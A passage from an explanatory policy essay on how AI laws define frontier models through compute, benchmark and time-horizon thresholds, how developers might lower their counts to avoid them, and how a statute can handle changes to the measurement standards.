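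A legislature that sets a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in a statute has made the policy decision. But the counting rules can still determine which developers the law covers, depending on whether they count only the final training run or also the operations used to train a teacher model. Whoever writes those rules therefore also needs protection from lobbying.

Developers can also change how they train. If they respond to a threshold by building less powerful models, the law may have achieved its purpose, but they may be able to lower the count without making the model much weaker. Casper and colleagues point out that machine-generated training data are cheap but use a lot of computing power, while human-written data are expensive but use almost none. A developer that planned to use 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations might pay experts to write material that would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ operations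 to generate. Its total would fall to 9 × 10²⁵, below California's threshold, and the model might be just as capable. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend a separate threshold for development cost, so that a developer who avoids one threshold is likely to cross the other.

They also want frequent updates, perhaps every three or six months, because better methods let developers do more with the same computing power. They would leave these updates to government offices, standards bodies or both. Under the model mandate, the Board could update the counting method but not the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold, while in California, a state department is asked to recommend changes to the legislature every year. The Commission can act faster, but California's legislators would have to vote for any change that brought more developers under the law.

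Hassabis's plan would give a single body more influence over the outcome than any of these laws does, because that body would both write the tests for release and decide which models must take them. A set of benchmarks would identify the frontier models, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*.

When a law relies on reported scores, any update to the benchmarks or tests could change which models companies may sell. Suppose the law defines a frontier model as one that scores at least 60 per cent on some benchmark. Once the leading models reach 95 per cent, the body replaces the benchmark with a harder one, on which the same models score 30. If the threshold stays at 60, the law no longer covers any of them. If the body lowers it to 25, the law might also cover a small company's model that scored only 50 on the old test, because models do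 not always rank in the same order on a new test. No formula can convert the old threshold into a new one, so somebody has to choose it, and a company with a product waiting for release might lose more from that choice than the body spends in a year.

Hassabis's proposal to wait until the tests have proved reliable is sensible, but a test that works when little depends on it may stop working once a model's release depends on it. Credit ratings had a respectable record with ordinary company bonds for decades before banks began designing mortgage securities to earn AAA ratings.

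### Choosing a remedy

Lawmakers have four main ways to attach consequences to a figure without letting its authors decide who bears them.

| Remedy | What it achieves | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature sets the threshold | The Board does not choose the line | The line goes out of date, and a change of method can still move models across it |
| The law uses several measures | A developer gains less from managing any one of them | Testing costs more, and the measures may conflict |
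| The regulator adjusts the figure | The Board's measure can stay the same for every reader | Lobbyists turn to the regulator, and generous adjustments can empty the law |
| The regulator reviews the threshold when a measure changes | A new method does not change the law by accident | The old measure may stop working before the review ends |

A threshold set in statute is the most democratic of these options and also the hardest to maintain. If time horizons doubled every six months, the leading models would reach 16 times a 24-hour threshold within two years of first reaching it, and many small developers might have passed it too. The legislature can reduce the stakes by setting several thresholds, such as a duty to report at 8 hours, an outside audit at 24 and a licence at 100. A developer just above one threshold would then face only one more duty, and would have less to gain from disputing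 the exact figure.

Using several measures makes a law harder to avoid only if exceeding the threshold on any one of them triggers it. If a law applied only to models that exceeded both a time-horizon threshold and a computing threshold, a developer could avoid it by staying below either one. A law that applied to models exceeding either threshold would cover some harmless models, but the regulator could exempt those individually.

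Many loan agreements use the figures in a company's accounts to limit how much it may owe. When new accounting standards put most leases on the balance sheet from 2019, some companies could have broken these limits without borrowing any more. To deal with such changes, agreements often keep applying the old accounting rules to the limit until the lender and the company agree on a new limit.

An AI law could treat thresholds in the same way. The Board's technical changes can take effect automatically when they affect only what a developer reports, but they should not move anyone across a legal line before the government has looked at the result. A legislature could add this to the statute:

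> 1. A threshold in this Act applies to a figure that the Authority calculates from results published under the Board's standards.
> 2. The Authority shall publish the rule it uses for this calculation, including which scoring method counts and how it treats uncertainty.
> 3. When the Board changes a measure, the threshold applies to the old measure until the Authority adopts a threshold for the new one. Until then, developers shall report both measures.
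> 4. If the old measure no longer works, models that were already above the threshold remain covered. The Authority shall decide on each new model separately, for no longer than six months.

The second paragraph matters most because an agency that had to name its scoring method could not adopt the Board's main figure without noticing that it had made a choice. It might still choose METR's usual rule and exempt GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's rivals could challenge that choice in court and cite the 71-hour estimate from the published results.
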